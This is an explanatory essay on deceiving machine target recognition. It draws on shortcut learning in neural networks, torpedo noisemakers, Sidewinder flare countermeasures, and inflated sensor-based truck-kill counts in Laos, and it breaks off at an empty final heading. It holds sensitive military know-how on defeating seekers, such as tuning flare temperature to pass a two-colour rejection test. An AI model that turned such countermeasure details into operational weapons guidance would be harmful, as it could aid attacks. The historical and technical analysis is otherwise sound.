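# Battlefield deception against machine targeting and what it reveals about learned objectives

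## How a machine recognises a target, and three ways to deceive it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and classifies targets in sensor data without a human operator. Engineers have worked on it since the 1970s. Simpler devices that react to a target on their own are older, including mines and torpedoes with a seeker (the part of a guided weapon that senses a target and steers towards it). All of them respond to things a sensor can measure, such as heat, sound, weight, shape or radar echo. Armies learned during the Second World War to imitate those things, hide them or send false signals in their place, and they now do the same to recognition systems built with machine learning.

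*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Sensor readings trigger the weapon when they fit a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The definition does not require AI, and it includes mines and some of the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles.

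### From sensor to action

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, reduces all these systems to three steps: sensor, analysis and force. In a typical anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate and a spring does the analysis. A weight above about 10 kg compresses the spring far enough to set off the mine.

Most systems use software to recognise a target, rather than a mechanical trigger such as a spring. The sensor produces numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the loudness of each frequency. The software uses these numbers to compute features, such as the length of a bright patch or the spacing between peaks in loudness, and combines the features into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm or acts.

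Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. The picture may cover many square kilometres and contain only a handful of vehicles. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic three-stage design for recognising targets in these pictures to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. The first stage quickly discards areas that plainly hold no target. The second, slower stage tries to separate targets from natural clutter such as trees. The third assigns a type to whatever is left, using features such as the arrangement of the strongest reflecting points.

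The first pass often uses a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. In its simplest form, the detector takes the average brightness m of the cells around a spot, multiplies it by a fixed factor a, and flags the spot if its own brightness exceeds a × m. Over a rough sea, m rises and so does the threshold. Engineers choose a so that ordinary background crosses the threshold at an acceptable rate. This controls false alarms from background only, so a worthless object that reflects radar as strongly as a tank will cross the threshold as often as a tank does.

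Any threshold is a compromise. Lowering it catches more faint targets and lets in more false alarms; raising it does the reverse.

Systems differ in what they do after an alarm. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, uses deep learning to mark objects in drone video and satellite images, and leaves the next step to a human analyst. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, includes 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 50 used recognition software only to advise a person, and 49 could engage targets themselves. A deception can work on either kind, though with Maven it also has to fool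 the analyst.

### Target class and proxy feature

A system's target class is the set of things its designer wants it to find, such as working missile launchers. No sensor measures whether an object belongs to that class, so the designer has to pick a proxy feature, a measurable property that stands in for membership. Article 36 similarly writes of characteristics "taken as a proxy for the target".

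Mines show the gap between a weapon's target class and the proxy feature it detects. An anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but it detects weight on a plate, so children and cattle can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine has a different target class, but its sensor differs only in having a higher threshold, around 150 kg. A weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines would strike civilian lorries as readily as armoured vehicles, so its chance of hitting a military target would depend largely on how much civilian traffic was on the road.

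A tighter profile helps up to a point. A weapon that responded only to the acoustic signature of one enemy ship would hit very little else, but it might also miss that ship if the ship's signature that day differed too much from the recorded one.

### Three ways to set the rule

An engineer can write the rule by hand. In 2017 SIPRI found that recognition software in existing weapons mostly relied on simple criteria: shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. Anyone who knows such a rule, including an enemy who has captured the weapon, can work out which objects will trigger it, even ones nobody has tested.

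Template matching replaces the written rule with a library. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) lists it as one of two classic approaches to radar recognition; the other extracts features such as the width of the highest peak in the signal. The program compares a new image with every stored one and gives it the label of the closest match. The usual measure of closeness for sonar images, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019), is normalised cross-correlation. For a new image with pixel values a and a stored image with pixel values b, it is

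r = Σ(a − mean a)(b − mean b) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(b − mean b)²]

where the sums run over all pixels. Two images that differ only in overall brightness and contrast score 1, and unrelated images score near 0. Some template always comes out closest, even for an object that is nothing like any of them, so a practical system still needs a threshold on r. Radar adds a difficulty of its own. Zhou and colleagues point out that a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so the library has to hold many views of each target.

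The third way is to train a neural network on images that people have labelled with the right answer. An optimisation program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs agree with the labels. This approach has dominated research on radar recognition since the 2010s. People don't write the recognition rule themselves, and they can't simply read it off the weights afterwards. Article 36 adds that the things that cause false alarms in such a system may not visibly resemble the target.

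### What training minimises

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels. With n training images x, their labels y, and a network f with weights w, the program searches for weights that make

L(w) = (1/n) Σ penalty(f(x; w), y)

as small as it can. Only the images and the labels enter this formula. The designer's reason for labelling an image "launcher" appears nowhere in it, so any regularity that lowers L will do. In radar images of vehicles, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that networks made use of the ground around the vehicle.

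An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a hypothetical case in which every warship in the training images has a grey hull and every container ship has a black, blue or green one. A rule based on hull colour and a rule based on guns and masts would both label every image correctly, so more training on the same images gives no reason to prefer either. If a navy then paints a destroyer blue, the colour rule labels it a container ship, while the other rule still labels it a warship. This can happen because two functions that agree at every point of a finite set can disagree anywhere else.

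A learned system's training distribution is the range of examples and conditions it was trained on. The blue destroyer is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training examples. Hull colour here is a shortcut, a proxy feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) gives much the same definition. Engineers usually keep back some images for a final test, but if those images come from the same harbours and fleets, the warships in them are also grey and the colour rule passes the test.

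When two rules fit the training data equally well, other factors must determine which one the network learns. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that in real images the shortcuts predicted the label less well than the intended features did, but were more "available", roughly meaning easier for training to pick up. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often rely on local texture where people rely on shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which cites that result, also found that using smaller batches of examples at each training step reduced the reliance on shortcuts. Batch size, which has nothing to do with ships, can therefore apparently influence which of two equally accurate rules the network learns.

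### Decoys, camouflage and spoofing

The failures described so far were accidents, but an opponent can also cause them on purpose. The simplest way to sort these methods is by the error each one produces.

A decoy is a worthless object that shows the proxy features without belonging to the target class. It causes a false positive, meaning that the system reports a target where there is none. Finabel (2025), a European body for cooperation between armies, quotes the American military definition of a decoy as an imitation "intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". The imitation has to match what the sensor detects. An inflatable tank with the right outline may fool an aerial camera but not a sensor that detects engine heat. Noisemakers and flares can draw off homing weapons without looking like a ship or an aircraft, because those weapons' sensors respond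 to sound or heat.

Camouflage removes or alters the proxy features of a real target so that the system misses it (a false negative). A US Army manual summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2011) distinguishes hiding, blending, disguising, disrupting and decoying. The first four are different ways to make the enemy miss or misidentify a target. Camouflage must closely fit the sensor. For example, the manual advises soldiers who cut branches for cover to prefer conifers, because cut conifer keeps the infrared response of living leaves for longer. Camouflage can also lead friendly troops to fire on a vehicle they fail to recognise.

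A disguise can produce both errors at once. The blue destroyer is a false negative for a warship detector and a false positive for a container-ship detector.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal so that its measurement is wrong. A satellite-navigation receiver under a spoofing attack, for example, computes the wrong position. With a flare, by contrast, the heat sensor measures correctly, and the mistake comes later, when the system treats heat as an aircraft. Sending back a delayed copy of a radar pulse is a borderline case. The radar receives real radio energy, but the distance it calculates from the delay is false, so this counts here as spoofing. The distinction matters in practice. A better recognition rule might separate flares from aircraft, but if the rule has only a false measurement to work with, its input is already wrong.

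### What six decoys do to a good detector

Decoys can also do great damage without exploiting any flaw in the rule. Suppose an area holds 100 objects, of which 2 are missile launchers. A detector fires on 90% of launchers and on 1% of everything else. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(launcher | alarm) = P(alarm | launcher) × P(launcher) / P(alarm)

= (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.65

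Launchers trigger about 65% of the alarms. Now the enemy adds 6 decoys, good enough that the detector raises an alarm for 90% of them too.

| Objects | Number | Chance of an alarm | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 2 | 90% | 1.80 |
| Ordinary objects | 98 | 1% | 0.98 |
| Decoys | 6 | 90% | 5.40 |

Real launchers now account for 1.80 of the 8.18 alarms, or about 22%. An attacker who fires one missile at each alarm now uses about 4.5 missiles for every real launcher targeted, up from about 1.5.

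The detector has not changed. Its probability of detection and probability of false alarm, which Zhou and colleagues list among the standard measures of such systems, would be the same as before on the original 100 objects. But the false alarm rate across everything in the area that is not a launcher has risen from 1% to about 6%, because the enemy has changed what is there.

Raising the threshold will not fix this. If launchers and decoys produce the same spread of scores, any threshold lets both through at the same rate. Even a threshold that excluded all 98 ordinary objects would leave 2 launchers for every 6 decoys, so 25% of the detections would be real launchers. To do better, the system needs a measurement that differs between launchers and decoys.

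Camouflage also lowers the share of alarms that are real, because the detector finds fewer launchers. If netting halves the detection rate for launchers to 45%, the detector misses more than half of them, and the real share of alarms falls from 65% to 48% even without decoys. With the 6 decoys as well, it falls to about 12%.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the detector works inside. The alarms would look the same whether the decoys were indistinguishable from launchers in everything the sensor measures or were plywood boxes that shared only one feature with a launcher. What, then, does a successful deception show about what the machine was tracking?

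## Homing weapons and their decoys: noisemakers and flares

This question has a fairly definite answer for the first homing weapons, because engineers built the recognition rule into the hardware. Torpedoes that steer by sound and missiles that steer by heat have also faced decoys for decades, and each side has changed its equipment in response to the other.

### The T5 torpedo

The German navy received its first 80 T5 torpedoes on 1 August 1943, for use against the warships that escorted Atlantic convoys. The T5's seeker steered by propeller noise. A fast propeller lowers the pressure around its blades until bubbles of vapour form and collapse loudly, a process called cavitation. The designers tuned the T5 to the pitch of the noise from an escort's propellers, and it worked against ships moving at 10 to 18 knots.

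The first version carried two hydrophones (underwater microphones) inside a funnel-shaped baffle in its nose. When the sound was stronger on one side, an electropneumatic device turned the rudder to that side. The hydrophones could pick up a ship doing 15 knots from roughly 450 metres, so a U-boat crew only had to aim the torpedo to pass near the ship.

A homing torpedo could turn on the U-boat that fired it without any enemy decoy, because a U-boat under way showed much the same proxy feature as an escort, propeller noise. The crew of U-862 had to crash-dive when one of their own torpedoes circled back, and another may have sunk U-972, though this is unconfirmed. The U-boat command ordered crews to dive to 60 metres and keep completely silent after firing.

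### Foxer and its price

The Allies had intelligence about an acoustic torpedo by 1943 and were already working on a countermeasure when U-boats made the first large attack with the T5, on convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 that September. The U-boats sank three escorts and six merchant ships.

The British countermeasure was Foxer, a decoy made of perforated metal pipes. It weighed about 1,400 kg, and a ship towed it about 200 metres astern. It made noise as water cavitated in the holes and the pipes banged together. An American version, FXR, came from a device for sweeping acoustic mines. It had two parallel steel bars that flexed and clashed in the flow of water. Above 1 kHz it made about 20 decibels more noise than the ship towing it, or a hundred times the acoustic power. A T5 that came within range turned towards the louder source. The decoy was too small to hit, so the torpedo circled it until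 the battery ran down.

A noisemaker's position mattered as well as its loudness. If a torpedo comes up from astern and passes over a single noisemaker, the ship is then straight ahead and the noisemaker is behind. Halfway between them, the torpedo is equally far from both, so the noisemaker's only advantage is that it is 20 decibels louder. If the seeker is more than 20 decibels less sensitive to the rear than to the front, it receives a stronger signal from the ship, and the torpedo carries on towards the ship. Studies after the September attacks concluded that one noisemaker was not good enough against a torpedo with reduced sensitivity to the rear, which is apparently why a ship could tow Foxers in pairs.

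German crews fired some 650 to 700 T5s during the war, and 77 hit, roughly one in nine. Foxer usually gets the credit for this low hit rate and probably explains much of it, but the figures combine ships that towed a decoy with ships that didn't, and some of the torpedoes would have missed anyway.

An escort towing the decoy gave up much of its ability to find submarines in return for protection from one kind of torpedo. The decoy's noise drowned out the echoes that the ship's own sonar relied on, so the escort couldn't detect another U-boat closing on the convoy. U-boat crews, who called the decoy the circular saw, could detect it from far away and learn where the convoy was. A ship couldn't tow it faster than 14 knots, and it wore out quickly.

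Germany responded with the T11, a version of the T5 designed to ignore towed noisemakers. Testing finished too late for it to see action, though salvagers later found at least three in the wreck of U-534, which British aircraft sank on 5 May 1945. After the war the US Navy replaced Foxer, which made noise across a wide band, with Fanfare, a towed decoy that sounded like a ship's propeller. The change makes sense as a precaution against more selective seekers. A loud noise at the right pitch was enough to draw off a T5. A torpedo that also compared the pattern of the sound with a propeller's could reject a Foxer, but a good enough Fanfare would match that pattern too.

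### How a spinning disc steers a missile

Heat-seeking missiles went through a longer version of the same sequence. The best-known family is the American Sidewinder, or AIM-9, which first saw combat in 1958. Its designers chose infrared because jet engines give off so much heat, according to *Freedom's Flying Snake*, a history of the missile. The missile therefore used hot metal as its proxy feature for "enemy aircraft". According to the defence analysis website Air Power Australia, an early model, the AIM-9B, could detect nothing cooler than a tailpipe, so a pilot had to fire it from behind the target.

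The Soviet Union copied the Sidewinder after one stuck in the wing of a Chinese MiG-17 in 1958. The copy, which NATO called the Atoll, was so close to the original that American engineers could model it accurately. In *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)*, Toothman and Loughmiller (1971) simulated the missile against two types of American jet releasing flares. The Naval Research Laboratory has since declassified their report, which explains how the seeker worked.

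A mirror in the missile's nose focuses the scene onto a spinning disc called a reticle, with a single heat detector behind it. Half of the disc carries a checkerboard of clear and opaque patches in 15 rings. The other half lets through a uniform fraction of the heat. A small hot source therefore produces six pulses while the checkerboard passes across it, then a constant signal for the other half of the turn. The timing of the pulses gives the direction of the source. If they arrive when the checkerboard covers the top of the view, the source is above the centre and the missile steers up. The strength of the pulses roughly indicates how far off centre the source is.

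The checkerboard is also a crude test of size. A sunlit cloud spreads across many patches at once, so the amount of heat getting through stays roughly constant and the pulses largely cancel. The seeker therefore selected for objects that were both hot and small, as flares are.

When an aircraft releases a flare, two sources fall on the disc and the detector adds their signals. To a first approximation the seeker then steers towards a weighted average. If S₁ and S₂ are the strengths of the signals from the aircraft and the flare, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their directions, the aim lies at

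θ = (S₁θ₁ + S₂θ₂) / (S₁ + S₂)

As an approximation, a heat seeker can be treated as aiming at the average position of the sources it sees, weighted by brightness. A flare three times as bright as the engine then pulls the aim three quarters of the way towards itself. Toothman and Loughmiller show that this approximation can fail badly. For example, two equally bright sources in neighbouring rings of the seeker's checkerboard pattern can cancel out and leave no signal to steer by. Their simulation therefore adjusted the strength of each source for the size and position of its image, then corrected for interference between the two.

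The flare and the jet also separate quickly. A flare has no engine, and the one in the simulation had a terminal velocity of about 30 metres per second, the speed at which its drag equals its weight. Drag grows with the square of speed, so if the jet releases the flare at 240 metres per second, eight times that speed, the drag starts at 64 times the flare's weight. A second later, the flare is roughly 120 metres behind the jet. The AIM-9B had an instantaneous field of view of 4°, which is about 70 metres across at a distance of one kilometre. Unless the missile is almost directly behind the jet, either the jet or the flare soon drops out of view. The missile is already aimed closer to the flare, which is brighter, so it usually loses the jet.

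Another weakness of the spinning disc is that the signal fades near its centre, where the patches are so narrow that even a small image covers several of them. A seeker that is tracking well holds the aircraft there, so a flare moving outwards gives a growing signal while the aircraft gives hardly any.

The flare worked in most of the simulated engagements, but in many of them only if the pilot released it within a narrow interval. Part of its effect was on the Atoll's fuze, which sets off the warhead, rather than on the missile's steering. The fuze also responded to heat. It had two channels pointed at different angles, and it fired only if a hot object crossed from one to the other within 25 milliseconds. Only a nearby object crosses that fast, so the crossing time was a proxy for the target being near. A flare passing close to the missile met the condition and could set off the warhead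 too early.

The study covered only a few situations. Later measurements also showed the flare to be considerably brighter than in the early data the study used, so the study may well have understated the effect. FTD (1974), a report from the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, described airborne tests rather than simulations. The tests used standard American flares against American Falcon missiles and real Atolls, the missile the flares had to defeat.

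### Rise time and motion

To make missiles resist flares, designers looked for differences between flares and aircraft. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles*, an enthusiast's compilation, lists several, including how fast the energy rises, where the flare sits relative to the aircraft, how it decelerates, and how it compares with the aircraft in two infrared bands.

The simplest test for a flare is rise time. A flare reaches full brightness a fraction of a second after it ignites, while an engine's heat normally changes more slowly. A circuit can treat a sudden jump in the signal as a flare and hold the missile on its previous course for a moment. Aircrews sometimes release flares before anyone has launched a missile, and the test can't detect a flare that is already burning when the seeker first picks up the scene, because the signal doesn't jump.

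A seeker can use motion to identify a flare, because the drag described above makes the flare fall behind abruptly. If one of two sources does this, the seeker can discard it. It can also use position, for example by favouring the upper of two sources on the assumption that flares drop. But a flare's position depends partly on where the aircraft's builders put the dispenser. Of the two jets in Toothman and Loughmiller's study, the F-8 ejected its flares downwards and the F-4B ejected them slightly upwards.

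Flare designers can change all of these features, and they knew this as early as 1971, when Toothman and Loughmiller recommended that the navy study flares with less drag and a different pattern of brightness over time.

### The two-colour test

Colour looks harder to fake, because it follows from temperature. A hotter body emits more at every wavelength, but the increase is steepest at short wavelengths. Planck's law gives the radiance B of an ideal black body, meaning the power it emits per unit of area, solid angle and wavelength:

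B(λ, T) = (2hc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here λ is the wavelength, T the temperature in kelvins, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant.

Suppose a seeker measures heat at 2.3 and at 4.0 micrometres and divides the first reading by the second. A larger or nearer source raises both readings by the same factor, so size and distance cancel out. If the air absorbs both wavelengths equally, the ratio R depends only on temperature:

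R(T) = (4.0/2.3)⁵ × (e^(14,388/4.0T) − 1) / (e^(14,388/2.3T) − 1)

The number 14,388 is hc/k in micrometre-kelvins, and the first factor comes to 15.9. For engine metal at 900 K,

R = 15.9 × 53.4 / 1,043 ≈ 0.8

and for a flare burning at 2,000 K,

R = 15.9 × 5.04 / 21.8 ≈ 3.7

A seeker that rejects every source with a ratio above 2 will keep the engine and discard the flare. Making the flare cooler helps because it lowers the ratio, while making it bigger leaves the ratio unchanged.

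| Temperature of source | Ratio R | Radiance at 4.0 micrometres, relative to 900 K |
|---|---|---|
| 900 K | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 K | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,500 K | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 K | 3.7 | 10.6 |

A flare that burns at 1,000 K has a ratio of 1.1 and passes the test. At 4.0 micrometres, however, each patch of its surface emits only about a seventh as much as an equal patch at 2,000 K, so it needs about seven times the burning area to give the same signal. This is achievable with flares containing material that ignites on contact with air, whose flames can be several metres across, compared with less than a metre for the usual magnesium type.

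The missile's designers could respond by lowering the threshold from 2 to 1. The missile would then reject the 1,000 K flare, but it would also reject an engine that ran 100 degrees hotter than the one in the example, because this measure would not distinguish that engine from the flare.

The carbon dioxide in jet exhaust emits strongly in a narrow band a little above 4 micrometres, so a seeker can use this band to distinguish an aircraft from a simple black body. Flare makers have responded with compositions that produce plenty of hot carbon dioxide as they burn. *Advanced spectral flares against heat-seeking missiles*, a brochure from the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, advertises flares for missiles that discriminate by spectrum, in the same size as two older types. The company claims they are combat-proven. The newest version of the shoulder-launched Stinger missile adds an ultraviolet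 channel, where flares still differ from burning jet fuel. This is an early case of combining several sensors so that a decoy has more to match.

### The AIM-9P and the Soviet flares

A rejection test can look excellent if engineers try it only on flares they already have. The best-known example is the AIM-9P, a Sidewinder designed to reject flares. People often repeat the story without a source, but it comes from a witness, John Manclark, who commanded the US Air Force's 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron from 1985 to 1987. The squadron flew Soviet-designed MiGs so that American crews could train against them, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG*.

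Manclark told the story to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman in 2012. The story seems to come from a public talk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg* reports that Manclark spoke about the once-secret programme at an event in Virginia on 31 July, and *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) was already quoting Sweetman's report on 3 August.

The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (2017) reproduces the fullest version. The CIA had obtained a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan. Manclark's mechanics had no manual, "just a thing with wires coming out of it", but they had it working on a MiG-21 in four hours. In tests in 1987, the AIM-9P ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but it went for the Soviet flares, which Manclark remembered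 as "dirty, and none of them looked the same". He put this down to differences in burn time, intensity and separation (presumably how the flare parted from the aircraft).

This is one officer's recollection after 25 years. Manclark was well placed to know, and the date fits his time in command, but he didn't give the number of trials or the hit rates. His explanation is less certain than the result, because the Soviet flares differed from the American ones in at least three ways and the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

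The explanation is still plausible, as the two-colour test shows. Any threshold between 0.8 and 3.7 perfectly separates the 900 K engine from the 2,000 K flare. If engineers test against only that flare, they have no reason to prefer a threshold of 1 to a threshold of 3. But if an enemy then uses a flare that burns at 1,500 K and has a ratio of 2.5, a threshold of 1 rejects it, while a threshold of 3 accepts it as an engine.

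The AIM-9P's designers wanted a missile that would reject anything other than an aircraft, but they could only build and check one that rejected the flares in American stores. Each feature they added to tell flares from aircraft was a proxy, as heat had been, and they tuned it to the decoys they had. No learning algorithm was involved, but the missile failed against Soviet flares in much the same way as a network trained only on grey destroyers would fail on a blue one.

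Knowing about the problem in advance may not have been enough to fix it. Manclark said that whenever the Americans built a simulator of a Soviet surface-to-air missile, the real missile turned out to be different when they obtained one. Engineers can retune a seeker for new flares, much as they can retrain a network on new paint schemes, but they need examples, which in this case came from a wreck in Afghanistan.

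### The missed shot over Syria

People gave a similar explanation when a much newer missile missed its target in June 2017. On 18 June, Michael Tremel, a US Navy pilot, fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder at a Syrian Su-22 that had just bombed American-backed forces near Raqqa. The AIM-9X forms an infrared image of its target, which should make it far better than the AIM-9P at telling an aircraft from a flare. It missed, and Tremel shot the Su-22 down with a radar-guided missile.

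Within days, the *National Interest* reported as fact that the Su-22's flares had drawn the missile off, while noting that the Pentagon had released no details. It cited Manclark's story and suggested that the AIM-9X might have the same weakness. *Popular Mechanics* offered the same theory. Lawrence (2017), in *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?*, called that article speculation and did not know how plausible it was.

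The pilots' accounts give the theory little support. That September, Tremel told a naval aviators' convention that he had lost sight of the missile's smoke trail and had "no idea what happened to the missile" (Seck, 2017, *'A Different Feeling'*). In Marine Corps Times' *The inside story of how a US Navy pilot shot down* (2018), he said he had thought at the time that he might have fired from too close for the fuze to work. *Here's The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down*, a summary of the convention panel by the defence news site TWZ, notes that nobody on the panel talked about the Su-22 releasing flares. The flares the pilots described were Tremel's, which he had dropped in front of the Syrian jet as a warning.

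TWZ attributed the miss to a malfunction and found no evidence for the flare theory. The theory is still conjecture, but it hasn't been ruled out, and outsiders can't easily check TWZ's assurance that engineers test the AIM-9X against all types of decoys. A single miss hardly needs a special explanation, since Sidewinders missed about a third of the time in the 1991 Gulf War, according to figures the National Interest cites. The cockpit recordings might show whether the Su-22 released any flares, but when TWZ asked for them, the military said they were classified.

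## Counting destroyed targets from sensor data: Laos and Kosovo

A pilot whose missile chases a flare can usually see that the other aircraft is still flying. In southern Laos, US Air Force crews attacking trucks at night and under jungle canopy often couldn't tell what they had hit. The Air Force had to estimate its success from indirect evidence, which could be wrong in the same ways as the evidence it used to find targets.

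### Listening for trucks

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. Operation Igloo White was the American attempt to monitor the trail electronically from 1968 to 1973. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors. Acoustic sensors hung in trees by their parachutes and picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors were spikes that buried themselves up to the antenna, which looked like a weed, and could detect a vehicle about 100 metres away. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, run by a unit called Task Force Alpha.

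*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, explains how analysts turned these signals into targets. Crews dropped sensors in strings along a road, so that a passing convoy set them off one after another. If two sensors 400 metres apart respond a minute apart, for example, the convoy is travelling at 24 km/h and should reach a point 4 km further on in ten minutes. Under a scheme called Commando Bolt, the centre calculated where a convoy would be and when, and aircraft bombed those coordinates, often in darkness or through cloud.

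The target class was trucks carrying supplies south, and the proxy feature was noise or vibration that moved along a road at the speed of a truck. The receivers also picked up stray radio traffic, so the signal sometimes came from somewhere other than the trail. Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at the centre in the early weeks, remembered recordings of voices that might have belonged to ground crew at an air base in Thailand or to the Saigon police. Someone had to listen for Vietnamese or Lao before ordering an attack.

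Commando Bolt's effectiveness was hard to judge. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes on moving targets. Air Force analysts thought that figure was too low because weather hid the results of many strikes. Air Force General Alton Slay later doubted that anyone could prove the scheme had destroyed a single truck.

### What counted as a destroyed truck

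Igloo White supplied sensor data for Commando Hunt, a series of seven bombing campaigns that lasted from November 1968 to March 1972. By the official count, AC-130 gunships destroyed or damaged the most trucks. These were transport aircraft fitted with side-firing guns, and they found targets with infrared and low-light television cameras. In the dry season of 1970–71, they accounted for 12,741 of the roughly 20,900 trucks that crews reported destroyed or damaged.

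The best source on how crews arrived at such numbers is Project CHECO (2020), a once-secret study that the Air Force's history programme wrote during the war and that is now online. Throughout that season, AC-130 crews reported a truck as destroyed if a 40 mm shell hit it directly, even if nothing burned or exploded. They reported it as damaged if a shell landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered this rule, which rested on a belief that a new incendiary shell would destroy any truck it hit and that fragments would do a lot of damage even from several metres away.

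Near the end of the season, the Air Force tested the belief by having gunships fire at standard American trucks at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. Near misses did little except flatten tyres. Some direct hits caused only minor damage that a mechanic could easily repair. Even sustained fire didn't always destroy a truck. The Air Force then told crews to report a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned.

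Applying the new rule to the season that had just ended cut the gunships' count of destroyed trucks from 10,112 to about 4,595. Most of the trucks removed from that count were reclassified as damaged, raising the damaged count from 2,629 to 6,137, so the combined total fell by only about 16%, from 12,741 to 10,732.

The number of fires and secondary explosions per truck in the crews' own reports had been a clue. In the 1969–70 season, crews reported about 22,000 fires and secondary explosions (fuel or ammunition exploding after a hit) and some 10,000 trucks destroyed or damaged, or 2.2 per truck. In 1970–71 they reported twice as many trucks but only 16,000 fires and explosions, or 0.8 per truck. Project CHECO found this curious. The looser rule would explain at least part of the drop, because crews no longer needed a fire to claim a truck.

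During the first Commando Hunt campaign, in 1968–69, analysts also used the truck count to estimate lost supplies. They assumed that each destroyed truck meant a loss of 2.09 tons and each damaged one 0.52 tons. The campaign's 4,356 destroyed and 1,653 damaged trucks therefore came to about 10,000 tons, although nobody had inspected the cargo. Nalty describes an even shakier estimate of 20,723 enemy deaths, which started from the assumption that air strikes killed 5% of the soldiers travelling down the trail.

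### Why other agencies discounted the totals

Several independent figures disagreed with the crews' reports for 1970–71.

| Method | Result for the 1970–71 season |
|---|---|
| Crew reports under the original rule | 16,226 trucks destroyed, 4,700 damaged |
| Air Force recalculation under the stricter rule | about 11,000 destroyed, 8,000 damaged |
| Trucks entering Laos minus trucks returning, from sensors, with an allowance for those missed | about 6,000 |
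| Task Force Alpha's estimate of the trucks in southern Laos at any one time | about 3,375 |

If the first row were right, North Vietnam would have lost its whole truck fleet in southern Laos nearly five times over in about seven months. The claims exceeded the estimated number of trucks in all of North Vietnam, yet reconnaissance aircraft kept photographing thousands there. North Vietnam asked its allies for a record number of new trucks, which suggests that the losses were real and heavy. But it asked for only 5,000 to 6,000, and not all of those were for Laos.

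Photographs of the strike sites had given an even lower figure a year earlier. Between December 1969 and June 1970, a reconnaissance wing received requests to check 4,747 claimed kills. It got good pictures for most of them and confirmed 171, fewer than 4%. The real number of kills was certainly higher, because some coordinates were wrong and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks under the trees. The wing's commander allowed for both problems and still thought the confirmed share should have been much higher.

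In 1970, Pacific Air Forces, the higher headquarters in Hawaii, pointed out that the sensor figures suggested no more than 2,100 trucks had entered Laos and stayed there. Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, replied that many trucks used roads without sensors. This was probably true, but the Air Force used the same kind of sensors to estimate how much cargo left Laos for the battlefield. If the sensors missed trucks coming in, they presumably missed trucks going out too.

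The estimate of cargo getting through was the Air Force's main evidence that the bombing worked. For 1970–71 it came to 7,070 tons out of 60,518, or under 12%. Analysts counted trucks at the last sensors before the border and subtracted any that crews reported destroyed beyond that point, so overcounting destroyed trucks would also lower this estimate and make the bombing look better. River traffic made up less than 1% of the estimate, although the North Vietnamese had hundreds of boats. A later Vietnamese official history put losses along the trail at only about 15%. That figure may well be too low, and it isn't directly comparable, because cargo stored in Laos or used by troops there never reached the South but wasn't lost either.

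The CIA had long been sceptical of such claims. In a memo from William Sullivan's years as ambassador to Laos, its analysts agreed with him that recent air strikes had been especially effective, "even allowing for the inflation known to exist in pilot reporting". At times the agency discounted the claims by as much as 75%. According to Nalty, it came to call the exercise a "numbers game" and argued that the only sound test was what the enemy could do in South Vietnam. By that test, the bombing was at most an inconvenience if North Vietnamese units there had enough supplies to fight when they chose.

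The CIA's test had a weakness as well, because a quiet month in the South might mean either that supplies were short or that North Vietnam was waiting for the Americans to leave. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, was more positive about the bombing. *Logistics and Force Diversion/Destruction Evidence on South Laos*, a memo now in the CIA's public archive, pointed out that both agencies could be right, since more supplies could be entering Laos while fewer were coming out.

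### What the North Vietnamese did about it

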